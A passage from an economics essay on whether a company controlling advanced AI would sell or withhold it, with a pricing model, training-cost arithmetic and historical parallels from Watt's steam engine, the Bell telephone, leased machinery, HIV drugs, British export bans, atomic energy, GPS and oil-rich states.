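The conjecture also did badly in one of the first tests to use real market prices. Alex Tabarrok and Tim Groseclose compared the prices of copyrighted e-books with those of public-domain e-books, which anyone can sell and which therefore sell for about what they cost to supply. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), copyrighted e-books started well above that price and did not get steadily cheaper. Tabarrok thinks publishers manage to commit to a price. Groseclose thinks readers who find a book too expensive choose another and never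 come back, so the publisher has no reason to cut the price for them. Under either explanation, even a company that sold copies of its AI might keep the price high.

The threat of competition can make outright sales more attractive to a monopolist, because customers who already own the product won't need to buy it from a rival. Bucovetsky and Chilton (1986), in *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry*, found that a monopolist who expects a rival will sell some units and rent others. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a sale is probably a long contract paid in advance, which gives the customer a discount and the seller some protection against later rivals.

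### Training costs and the number of sellers

At the competitive price of $5, no company could cover the cost of building the model. Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of AI into three parts: a large fixed cost for training a general model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each kind of work, and a low cost each time someone uses it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that training one of the most capable models cost about $100 million and that those then in development would cost about $1 billion. He expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

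*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) expresses the decision to train a model as

(τ − c) × U ≥ F

where τ is the price per unit of use, c is the cost of supplying it, U is the total use over the model's life (with later use counting for somewhat less), and F is the cost of training. Suppose that the model in the example lasts 24 months, and ignore interest. A sole seller charging $100 earns $250,800 over that time. Two sellers that somehow kept the price at $100 and split the customers would earn $125,400 each. A model that costs $200,000 to train can therefore support one seller but not two. If it costs $400,000, even a monopolist could pay for it only by charging different customers different prices, which would bring in up to $634,800. Some price discrimination may be the cost of having the model at all.

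Complete price competition is therefore unlikely to last unless someone else pays for the training. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that if customers can switch freely, AI providers will undercut one another until none earns anything, and then leave the market. Investors can delay this by covering losses in the hope of later profits. A company with another source of income can do the same, as Meta did when it gave away its Llama models while earning its money from advertising.

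Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Korinek and Vipra see a growing tendency toward natural monopoly in AI, because the more a leading model costs to train, the fewer companies a market of a given size can support. They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the company with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, so its lead may grow with each generation. If the loop were strong enough, the other companies would never catch up, but that requires AI to get better at research at least as fast as further progress gets harder.

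Korinek and Vipra also give reasons why one company might not dominate the market. The market is growing along with the cost of training, so it might support as many companies as before. Unlike a social network, a chatbot does not become much more useful when more people use it, so customers have less reason to gather around one supplier. Data from users improves a model, but additional data may improve it less and less, which would help companies that are behind. Korinek and Vipra also had to revise their account of the market. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 companies and laboratories had built a model better than the original GPT-4.

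Training a model that matches an existing one can also cost far less than training the first. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points to DeepSeek's R1, which matched an OpenAI model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Such figures usually cover only the final training run, as Korinek and Vipra note, so the whole project cost more. A cheap copy is possible only after someone has paid for an original, so R1 is better evidence that competitors will soon catch up with a leader than that many companies can afford to become one.

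A large company's advantage over a small one also depends on the balance between fixed and running costs. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and each user costs $5 to serve. A company with 10 million users has an average cost of $105 per user, while a rival with one million has an average cost of $1,005. Now suppose that training costs $100 million, but the model does so much computing for each answer that each user costs $500 to serve. The averages become $510 and $600, and the smaller company has a chance of competing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a shift toward models that use more computing on each task should leave more room for smaller firms. The shift would also raise the marginal cost, and therefore the lowest price that competition could bring.

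These forces make a handful of sellers more likely than a permanent monopoly or a market with hundreds of sellers. The feedback loop is the strongest reason to doubt this, because it is the only one of these forces that could put a company so far ahead that its rivals could never catch up.

### Using AI instead of selling it

An owner will keep its AI when

A > B + R

where A is what it would earn by using the AI while nobody else has it, B is what it would earn from its own use if customers had it too, and R is the profit from selling access. If the owner would have no profitable use for AI that everyone has, B is zero, and the rule is simply that own-use profit must exceed licence revenue after costs.

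Financial trading comes closest to meeting the condition. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that the total value of a trading advantage shrinks in proportion to the number of firms that have it. If the advantage is worth $100 million a year to one firm, two firms would make $50 million between them, or $25 million each. The owner would lose $75 million by sharing it, but a buyer would pay at most $25 million. Medical advice is different, because a correct diagnosis is worth just as much to one patient when other patients have theirs.

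An owner can also refuse some customers and serve the rest. Suppose the ten businesses in the example use the AI to make products that its owner could make too. If the owner stops selling to anyone, it loses $10,450 a month. If it cuts off only those ten, which were paying $100 each, it loses $950 a month, so it gains if it can make more than that from their markets. Cutting off a few competitors costs the owner much less than withholding AI from everyone, so it is more likely.

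The owner has less reason to cut businesses off if it can price discriminate. If it could charge each of the ten businesses $1,000, it would lose $9,950 by cutting them off. It would then gain from running their businesses itself only if it could run them better than they did, or if their products competed with its own.

In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) derives a similar condition for an AI supplier that also sells its own applications. The supplier can give rival applications slower answers or fewer features without cutting them off. It gains from doing this when the profit on the users it wins exceeds the revenue it loses from rivals who leave. Large profits on applications make this more likely, while a high price for access and easy switching make it less likely. Besanson also considers a supplier that sells its ordinary model to everyone and reserves a better one for itself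 and chosen partners. He expects the profits from this to last longer, because competition among ordinary models does not erode them.

Consumers can gain when an AI company enters its customers' business. If an application company adds its own markup to the AI company's, a single company doing both jobs may charge less. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds a similar gain, because a merged firm pays no licence fee to itself and so puts more effort into adapting the model. But the merged firm is tied to its own model, even when a newcomer's would be easier to adapt.

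Competition is the most important check on withholding AI. If another company sells an equally good model, the refused customer buys that one, and the owner loses revenue for nothing. In April 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy a start-up whose coding application ran on Anthropic's models, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) questions whether such refusals can work for long while customers can turn to other American companies or to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Refusals could work if every leading company refused the same customers, and Brookings notes that the three largest all have terms that restrict competing uses.

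Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup, while one with a narrow lead may do better to keep its best model and build products that rivals cannot yet match. This contradicts the sole-control argument, in which the company furthest ahead keeps its AI. Big Technology is probably right about models that still need skilled people and established businesses around them, since an owner that kept such a model would have to supply both itself. Its argument is less convincing for AGI, which could do most of the skilled work, and for markets such as trading, where the advantage disappears when others get the same model.

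A shortage of capital gives an owner reason to sell access to its AI. To replace its customers in medicine, law and manufacturing, it would need laboratories, licences and factories, which even AGI could not produce immediately. Selling access brings in money from all of those industries straight away, and a company that has to pay for its next training run may not be able to wait. Big Technology expects that withholding the best models would destroy much of a company's revenue from selling access, a serious problem for one about to offer shares to the public. Investors might provide the capital if they believed in the plan to replace customers, so a shortage is more likely to delay an owner than to stop it.

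Current law does little to force a sale. According to Brookings, American companies can often legally refuse to deal with competitors, even when they have monopoly power, and Congress is unlikely to change this soon. Korinek and Vipra suggest rules like those for electricity companies, which must offer similar customers similar terms. Such rules would prevent an owner from cutting off only the ten businesses in the example, but would not by themselves lower the $100 price that excludes the households.

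An owner that keeps its AI still needs someone to buy what it makes. This is a weak constraint on any one company, although people often give it as a reason why owners could not let workers become poor. If the professionals and households in the example lost their incomes and stopped buying, the company would raise its price to $1,000, sell only to the ten businesses, and earn $9,950 instead of $10,450, about 5% less. Those businesses need customers of their own, so owners as a group do depend on somebody having money to spend. But a company that paid higher wages to support demand would bear the whole cost, while nearly all of the extra spending would go to other companies.

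## Firms that controlled a technology: engines, telephones, leased machines and medicines

No company has yet been the only seller of AGI, but several have controlled earlier technologies that businesses or patients badly needed. We know roughly what they charged, who went without, and how long their control lasted.

### Watt's steam engine

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine had pumped water out of British mines since 1712, but it burned a lot of coal because each stroke heated and then cooled the cylinder. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam cooled while the cylinder stayed hot. Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, puts the duty of improved Newcomen engines at 7 to 10 million. Watt's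 engines reached 18 million at first and 26 million later.

Watt and his partner, the industrialist Matthew Boulton, persuaded Parliament to extend the patent to 1800. A mine that installed one of their engines paid for the parts and building work, then a yearly royalty of one third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. If a mine spent £3,000 a year on coal with an engine whose duty was 9 million, a Watt engine with a duty of 18 million would halve that bill. Boulton and Watt would collect £500, and the mine would keep £1,000, less the cost of the new engine.

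The royalty was a form of price discrimination, since mines that saved more on coal paid more. A mine beside a coalfield saved little, while Cornwall's copper and tin mines, which had to ship their coal from Wales, saved the most. Their owners welcomed the terms at first but came to resent them. Payments were highest in winter, when the mines pumped the most water and produced the least ore.

Few people went without steam power altogether, because the patent on the Newcomen engine had expired in 1733 and anyone could build one. Historians have traced about 2,200 engines built in Britain in the eighteenth century, and only about a fifth were Boulton and Watt's. Watt's patent did more harm to engineers who wanted to improve on his design. Jonathan Hornblower developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but it needed a separate condenser, and Boulton and Watt would not license theirs. Some Cornish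 mines installed engines that infringed the patent anyway, until the courts upheld it in 1799.

Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, argue that Watt's patent delayed the high-pressure steam engine, and with it economic development, by about 16 years. They calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year during the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years afterwards. This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 750 figure is an average for 1760 to 1800, which includes nine years before the patent. Their estimates also imply that total horsepower grew by about 5% a year both before and after the patent expired, from about 5,000 in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800 and 165,000 in 1830.

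Their evidence on fuel is better. Fuel efficiency changed little while the patent was in force, and rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. But it did not rise immediately after the patent expired. Nuvolari found that Cornish mine owners spent the first decade enjoying their freedom from royalties and neglecting their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on each engine's design and performance. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall and let others copy it. By 1844 the average duty of Cornish engines was above 50 million, and the best exceeded 100 million.

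The mines shared their results partly because investors typically held stakes in several mines and could benefit when an improvement at one spread to the others. Engineers worked from job to job, and publishing good results helped them find the next one. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, calculated that Cornwall's share of British steam engine patents fell from 9.38% before 1813 to 0.89% over the next forty years, when its engineers led the field. When Arthur Woolf tried to charge a royalty like Boulton and Watt's for his patented engine, most mines waited until the patent expired in 1818 to use it.

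Boldrin and Levine's critics attribute the delay in high-pressure engines to causes other than Watt's patent. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, blame the common belief that these engines were too dangerous. They argue that the patent may even have hastened their development by giving inventors a reason to look for engines that worked without a condenser. Manufacturers outside Cornwall kept choosing low-pressure engines until the late 1840s, long after Watt's patent had expired, which supports the point about fear. MacLeod and Nuvolari (2016), in *Inventive Activities, Patents and Early Industrialisation*, call the defence of Watt's patent ingenious but not completely convincing. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, used new archival material to argue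 that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license.

The patent probably slowed the improvement of pumping engines in Cornwall. It is much less likely to have delayed the whole industrial revolution, because steam was still a small part of the economy. *Intellectual Steam* (Organizations and Markets, 2010) cites the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

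### The Bell telephone

The Boston investors who owned Alexander Graham Bell's patents gained control of the American telephone business in 1879, when the telegraph company Western Union agreed to leave it to them, according to *Telephomania* (2014). Bell's managers saw the telephone as a substitute for the telegraph and served mainly businesses and well-off households in the larger cities. Unlimited local calls cost a household at least $56 a year on average in 1894, more than a month's pay for most workers, according to Gabel and Weiman's *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (1998).

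Bell's two basic patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894, and independent companies could then enter the business. Bell still held other patents, including an 1891 patent on an important transmitter, as Mises Wire notes. Gabel and Weiman compared average minimum rates for a year's unlimited local service before and after independent companies entered.

| | Business | Household |
|---|---|---|
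| Bell, 1894 | $68.10 | $56.00 |
| Bell, 1909, in places with no rival | $36.00 | $23.75 |
| Bell, 1909, in places with a rival | $41.25 | $22.80 |
| Independents competing with Bell, 1909 | $37.15 | $23.25 |

The country had 266,000 telephones at the start of 1894 and 6.1 million at the start of 1908, according to statistics in *early U.S. telephone competition* from AT&T, which had become Bell's parent company. Gabel and Weiman calculate that telephones per person grew by 9.7% a year in the last decade of the patents and 23.7% a year from 1894 to 1907. By then, independents had almost half of all telephones and had brought service to many places that Bell had ignored.

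Bell's household rates fell by nearly 60% even where it had no local rival. It probably cut them there to discourage rivals from coming, although AT&T cited similar figures in 1909 as proof that competition had made no difference. In 1894 it introduced a $150 plan with 600 calls in New York, where it charged $240 a year for unlimited calls, to deter competitors. Equipment was also getting cheaper, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. But almost half the fall in the local Bell companies' costs came from lower rent on their parent company's equipment, which suggests the parent had been making a large profit on it.

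Competition also increased price discrimination. Households paid 18% less than businesses in 1894 and 45% less in 1909 in places where Bell had a rival. Each company wanted as many subscribers as possible, because businesses would pay more for a telephone that reached more people. A company that charged a single price would have lost either revenue from businesses or the households that made its network worth joining.

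The competition did not last. The two companies in a town usually didn't connect their lines, so many businesses had to rent two telephones and complained about it. After 1907 AT&T bought some of its rivals and agreed to give others access to its long-distance lines if they stayed within a small territory. By 1914 Bell and its partners had 85% of the country's telephones. Rates stopped falling around 1910, and growth slowed to 5.1% a year, less than under the patents. Gabel and Weiman think the slowdown was partly because companies had already reached most of the customers who had been waiting for service. Sterling, Bernt and Weiss date the end of local competition to about 1921, when Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which made it easier for telephone companies to merge.

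Wisconsin tried to help customers by ordering rival telephone companies to connect their lines, but La Crosse and Janesville each ended up with one company. In La Crosse, the order covered only long-distance calls. Bell's customers could then subscribe to the larger local company and still use Bell's long-distance lines. Bell's share of the town's telephones fell from 25% in 1913 to 9% in 1918, and after that it had none. In Janesville, where the order also covered local calls, Bell grew and bought its rival in 1921.

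### Machines for rent

Renting helps a sole seller keep its price up, but it can also help customers who can't afford to buy. The United Shoe Machinery Corporation, formed by merger in 1899, refused to sell its most important machines. Shoemakers leased them for ten years at a time and paid largely according to how many shoes the machines worked on. When Judge Charles Wyzanski ruled against the company in 1953, he found that it met more than 75%, and probably 85%, of American demand for shoe machinery.

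Wyzanski accepted that the leases had made it easy to start a shoe factory. A small shoemaker needed little capital, got repairs without a separate charge, and paid the same rate as its largest competitor. But the leases also required customers to use United's machines at full capacity whenever they had work for them, so a factory that tried a rival's machine could end up paying for both. Because United included repairs in the rent, few independent repair firms existed, and a new machine maker had to build its own service network. United also accepted lower profits on the types of machine that had competitors and made up for this with higher profits on the others.

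The court ordered United to shorten its leases, drop the full-capacity clause, charge separately for repairs and offer its machines for sale. It also ordered the company to license its patents at a reasonable fee. Such an order, from a court or a government, is called compulsory licensing. Wyzanski would not break the company up, because it made nearly all its machines in one factory. The government, unsatisfied, went back to court, and in 1968 the Supreme Court held that judges must go further if a decree has failed to restore competition. United then agreed to reduce its market share to about a third. The economists Scott Masten and Edward Snyder argued in 1993 that the leases had been useful to shoemakers, since a company that earns money only while its machines run has good reason to keep them running.

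IBM also leased its machines, which sorted and counted punched cards, and required customers to use only IBM's cards in them. Heavy users needed more cards, so IBM's profit on cards worked much like a charge for each use. The Supreme Court ended the requirement in 1936, noting that IBM had let the federal government make its own cards in return for 15% more rent. The Justice Department sued again in 1952, saying that IBM owned more than 90% of the punched-card machines in the United States. Under a 1956 settlement, IBM had to offer its machines for sale and license its patents. Other firms could then buy IBM machines and rent them out for less. But the business was already moving to electronic computers, which IBM went on to dominate.

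The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, was too expensive for most offices to buy. It cost about $2,000 to make when an ordinary office copier sold for around $300, according to a 2002 paper by the business scholars Henry Chesbrough and Richard Rosenbloom. In 1959 the company, then called Haloid Xerox, offered it for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each further copy. An office could try the machine for very little, and those that liked it made about 2,000 copies a day. At that rate, an office would pay $1,615 for a month with 20 working days. The low monthly fee brought in small customers, while the charge per copy earned the company far more from large ones.

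Xerox's many patents protected it from rivals until the 1970s. The US Federal Trade Commission accused it of monopoly in 1973, and under a 1975 settlement Xerox had to license its patents at low royalties. Japanese companies soon sold small, cheap copiers to offices that Xerox had served poorly, and Xerox's market share fell steeply. The expiry of some early patents and IBM's entry into the market in 1970 also contributed to the fall.

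### What Bell Labs had to give away

The best test of compulsory licensing comes from another 1956 settlement, which ended an antitrust case against the Bell telephone companies. Bell kept its telephone monopoly but had to license all its existing patents to American companies, almost always without charge. The patents covered inventions from its research laboratory, Bell Labs, including the transistor. Martin Watzinger and three co-authors studied the results in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020).

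The settlement opened 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all US patents in force. An inventor who builds on a patented idea normally cites the earlier patent, so Watzinger and his co-authors counted how often later patents cited Bell's. They compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and technical field that had been cited about as often before the lawsuit. In the first five years after the settlement, other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

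The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry. Bell still ran most of the country's telephone service and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing subsidiary, so an outside company that improved a telephone exchange had almost nobody to sell it to. Free patents helped companies that could reach customers of their own, such as transistor makers. This is better evidence than the history of a single patent because it rests on thousands of patents and a comparison group. But citations measure new inventions, not the prices people pay, and the study could not test whether Bell would have invented less if it had expected to lose its patents.

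### HIV medicines

From 1996, doctors in rich countries could treat HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, with a combination of three drugs. In the United States, the death rate from HIV fell by almost half in one year. Patents let a few companies control the drugs, which cost more than $10,000 per patient a year in 2000. Very few people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa could afford them, and AIDS was killing more than a million people a year there.

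Drug companies could have charged Africans less and still made a profit on each pill, but they feared that cheap pills would be resold in rich countries, or that buyers there would demand the same discount. Sean Flynn, Aidan Hollis and Mike Palmedo (2009) added another reason for the high prices: in a very unequal country, a sole seller may earn the most by charging what only a rich minority can pay. The monopolist in the earlier example charged $100 and excluded a thousand households for the same reason.

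The companies had begun to negotiate discounts with some African governments in 2000, but prices fell much further once other manufacturers competed. India granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, so Indian firms could legally sell their own versions. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the three-drug combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year and to governments for $600. The original manufacturers then cut their prices in the poorest countries too. By 2007 the cheapest combination cost under $100, less than 1% of the price in 2000. In 2023 the Global Fund, an international body that pays for treatment, negotiated a price below $45 for a newer and better combination.

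To protect their patents, 39 drug companies sued South Africa over a 1997 law that would make it easier to import cheaper medicines. They dropped the case in April 2001 after worldwide protests. That November, World Trade Organization members affirmed that governments could use compulsory licensing to protect public health. Brazil issued a compulsory license in 2007 for efavirenz, an HIV drug that Merck was selling to it for $1.59 a pill, and bought an Indian version for about 45 cents.

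At the end of 2003, almost three years after Cipla's offer, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment, but by the end of 2009 the number had risen to 3.9 million. Nobody can say exactly how many people died because of patents, since clinics, tests and trained staff were also scarce. Some governments also delayed treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that South Africa lost more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005 because its government, whose president doubted that HIV caused AIDS, was slow to provide the drugs. Still, the high price alone was enough to prevent large treatment programmes, because no African government could afford one at $10,000 per patient per year.

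Even $100 a year was more than many patients could pay, and foreign taxpayers covered much of the cost through the Global Fund and an American programme that began in 2003. Cheap drugs allowed this aid to treat many more patients. The usual defence of patents, that they pay for research, applied only weakly here because Africa accounted for about 1% of the world's spending on medicines, so the companies could earn very little there at any price.

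### Why AI may be harder to copy

None of these firms gave up control by choice. Watt's and Bell's patents expired, American authorities forced United Shoe, IBM and Xerox to open their markets, and the drug companies faced manufacturers in a country that did not recognise their patents. Prices then fell quickly for telephones and HIV drugs, largely because rivals could obtain the product, study it and make their own. A patent also has to describe the invention. Chemists can analyse a pill, engineers can take a telephone apart, and even leased copiers stood in customers' offices.

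A company that offers AI only as a remote service keeps the model on its own computers and can protect it as a trade secret, which has no expiry date. An order to license patents would do little for rivals, because they would need the model's files and the knowledge of how to train it. Rivals can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but the company can refuse them access to the service.

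The forceps used in difficult births are an older example of a secret tool. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented an effective pair around 1600 and kept them secret for more than a century. The forceps helped patients who could afford the family's services, but other doctors could not copy them because they had never seen them. The family made its living from the forceps without selling them, much as an owner of AI might use it to run its own businesses.

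Unlike a patent, secrecy does not stop others from making the same discovery independently. Watt's patent let him prevent Hornblower from selling an engine that Hornblower had designed himself. An AI company relying on secrecy cannot stop a rival from training and selling an equally good model. Its control would therefore depend mainly on staying ahead, or on having chips and money that its rivals could not get.

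### What hand-picked cases can prove

Historians have studied these famous cases partly because the monopolies were large and eventually ended. If a firm never lost control, there are no later prices to compare with the ones it charged, and a firm that kept a secret may have left no records. The sample therefore probably makes private control look more temporary than it is. It may also make owners look greedier than they are, because a firm that charged modest prices and licensed freely would have attracted fewer lawsuits and less attention from historians.

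People have drawn the wrong conclusions from a few well-known examples before. MacLeod and Nuvolari point out that, until the 1980s, historians judged the whole British patent system by a handful of great inventors such as Watt. Some concluded that patents had made the industrial revolution possible, and others that patents had mattered very little.

A single case can still disprove a claim about what sole owners always do. Bell and the drug companies left out many people who later became customers at lower prices, so sole owners don't always sell as widely as they can. Nor do they always take the whole surplus, since Boulton and Watt let the mines keep two thirds of the fuel savings. But the share of these monopolies that ended is not a good estimate of the odds that an AI monopoly would end.

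## States that controlled a technology or a source of wealth

A company that keeps a technology to itself gives up sales. Governments get most of their revenue from taxes, so they can withhold a technology for decades in the hope of a military or industrial advantage, and several have tried.

### Britain's spinning machines

In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled British workers for jobs abroad, and emigrants who ignored an order to come home could lose their property. Acts in the 1770s and 1780s banned the export of textile machines, and even drawings and models of them. The mathematician Charles Babbage explained in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing, that Parliament feared foreigners would use the machines to compete with British manufacturers. He thought the policy sacrificed machine makers, who lost their foreign customers. The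 restrictions also hurt workers who could have earned more abroad.

Workers and machines got past the bans from the start. John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, moved to France in 1746, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France kept obtaining British workers and machines throughout the century. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789 and by the end of 1790 had rebuilt the mill's spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure it, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*.

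Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting the main textile machines until 1843. In between, a mechanic could legally move to Belgium and build a spinning machine there, but could not ship one from Manchester. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the policy, to show how the policy became self-contradictory and impossible to enforce. By the end, machine makers were lobbying to sell abroad, while many cotton manufacturers still wanted protection from foreign competitors. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* (Grace's Guide) adds that many industrialists expected the bans to push other countries into developing their own machines.

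The bans probably did little to keep cotton spinning out of most of the world. Comin and Mestieri put the average lag in adopting spinning machines at 130 years from 1779, which ends in about 1909, more than sixty years after Parliament lifted the last restriction. Most countries were slow to adopt the machines for other reasons, such as a lack of capital and skilled mechanics. Export controls like those the United States placed on AI models in 2026 could also leak. Nobody could memorise a trained model as Slater memorised a spinning machine, but a thief could copy its files, and researchers could take the methods abroad.

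### Atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government sole ownership of the material for atomic bombs and of the plants that produced it. It also barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, even Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Many members of Congress thought the United States could keep the secret of the bomb. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in 1952.

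Some benefits of atomic research reached the public during the government's monopoly. From August 1946 the government shipped radioactive isotopes from its reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to hospitals and laboratories, which used them in treatment and research. Patients could benefit from the technology even though no private company could own it. Similarly, if a firm kept its AGI to itself, its customers might still benefit from medicines designed with it.

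In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence. The monopoly had already failed, and Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear power stations that they might sell to other countries. American companies wanted to enter the business, and President Eisenhower had told the United Nations in December 1953 that the United States would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The government kept control of weapons and owned all reactor fuel until 1964.

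Opening nuclear technology to private firms did not produce cheap electricity. Companies hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability at $560 million per accident and promised to cover $500 million of it. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had predicted in 1954 that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear plants turned out to be very expensive to build.

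### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of satellites that the US military began to develop in 1973. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, and President Reagan then promised that civilians could use GPS free of charge. The military designed a precise signal for itself and a coarser one for everyone else. The coarser signal worked better than expected, and officials worried that enemies would use it to aim weapons, so from 1990 they added deliberate errors that could make a civilian user's position wrong by about 100 metres. The military made the civilian signal worse for security, rather than to protect sales of a more expensive version, as a monopolist might.

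During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military had too few military GPS receivers, so it bought thousands of civilian ones and temporarily switched off the deliberate errors in the civilian signal. The US Coast Guard later began broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error near the coast. President Clinton ended the errors in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. By then the military could jam the civilian signal in a war zone without degrading it everywhere, and Europe was planning a rival system. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought American businesses $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s.

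GPS was unusually easy to share because each additional receiver cost the US government nothing. AI uses chips and electricity for every answer, so a government that offered it to the public would have less computing power left for its own use.

In each case the government relaxed its control when foreigners already had the technology or would soon have an alternative. But historians know less about technologies that governments keep secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academics in the United States reinvented it a few years later, and it became the basis of secure online shopping. GCHQ did not disclose its discovery until 1997. If nobody outside the agency had invented it, the public might have waited much longer for the technology.

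### Oil revenue and democracy

AI could also change where governments get their money, as oil has in dozens of countries. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, that few of its people work to produce. Such a government needs little tax from its citizens, so it may have less reason to listen to them.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether reliance on oil made governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and compared the score with the country's oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He allowed for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic the country had been before. He estimated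 that oil would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points if its oil exports were worth about 45% of the economy, as they were in Nigeria and Kuwait. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people, did not.

The estimated effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field producing $10 billion a year. It would lose 0.93 points over five years if its average income was $800, but 0.16 if it was $8,000. He also found some support for the explanation about taxes, since governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic. When he included those taxes in the calculation, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%.

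These results came mainly from comparing countries, which may differ in ways Ross could not measure. A stricter method, known as country fixed effects, compares each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used this method. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied it to data from 1800 to 2006 and found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that resources might have harmed democracy in only eight of them.

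In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depended on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effects. Foreign companies also took most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced better terms on them. Countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Most of Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made more progress.

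Andersen and Ross had a good historical reason for their change of period, and they got the same result when they put the break in any year from 1982 to 1990. The change still deserves some suspicion because they proposed it after seeing the data, but the Middle East is a greater worry. Six of the eleven long-standing producers that they compared with other countries lie around the Persian Gulf, so events in one region could account for much of the difference.

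Countries whose oil production declines provide a better test, because the year of the peak depends on conditions at many separate oil fields and is hard to predict. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That count may mislead, since much of the world was becoming more democratic in the same period. After adjustment for the general trend among these producers, the countries' democracy scores rose by about 9 points on a 100-point scale within 15 years, and by about 13 points if they had peaked after 1980. Consistent with the theory, government revenue fell and protests for democracy became more common. Even so, the oil countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

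*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, by Schmoll and Swenson, says that researchers still disagree about whether a general "political resource curse" exists. It reports substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power, but much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies.

### Which governments shared the oil money

Whether a state shares its oil money doesn't depend only on whether it is a democracy. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, have had long-lived autocrats, and received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept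 most of the money.

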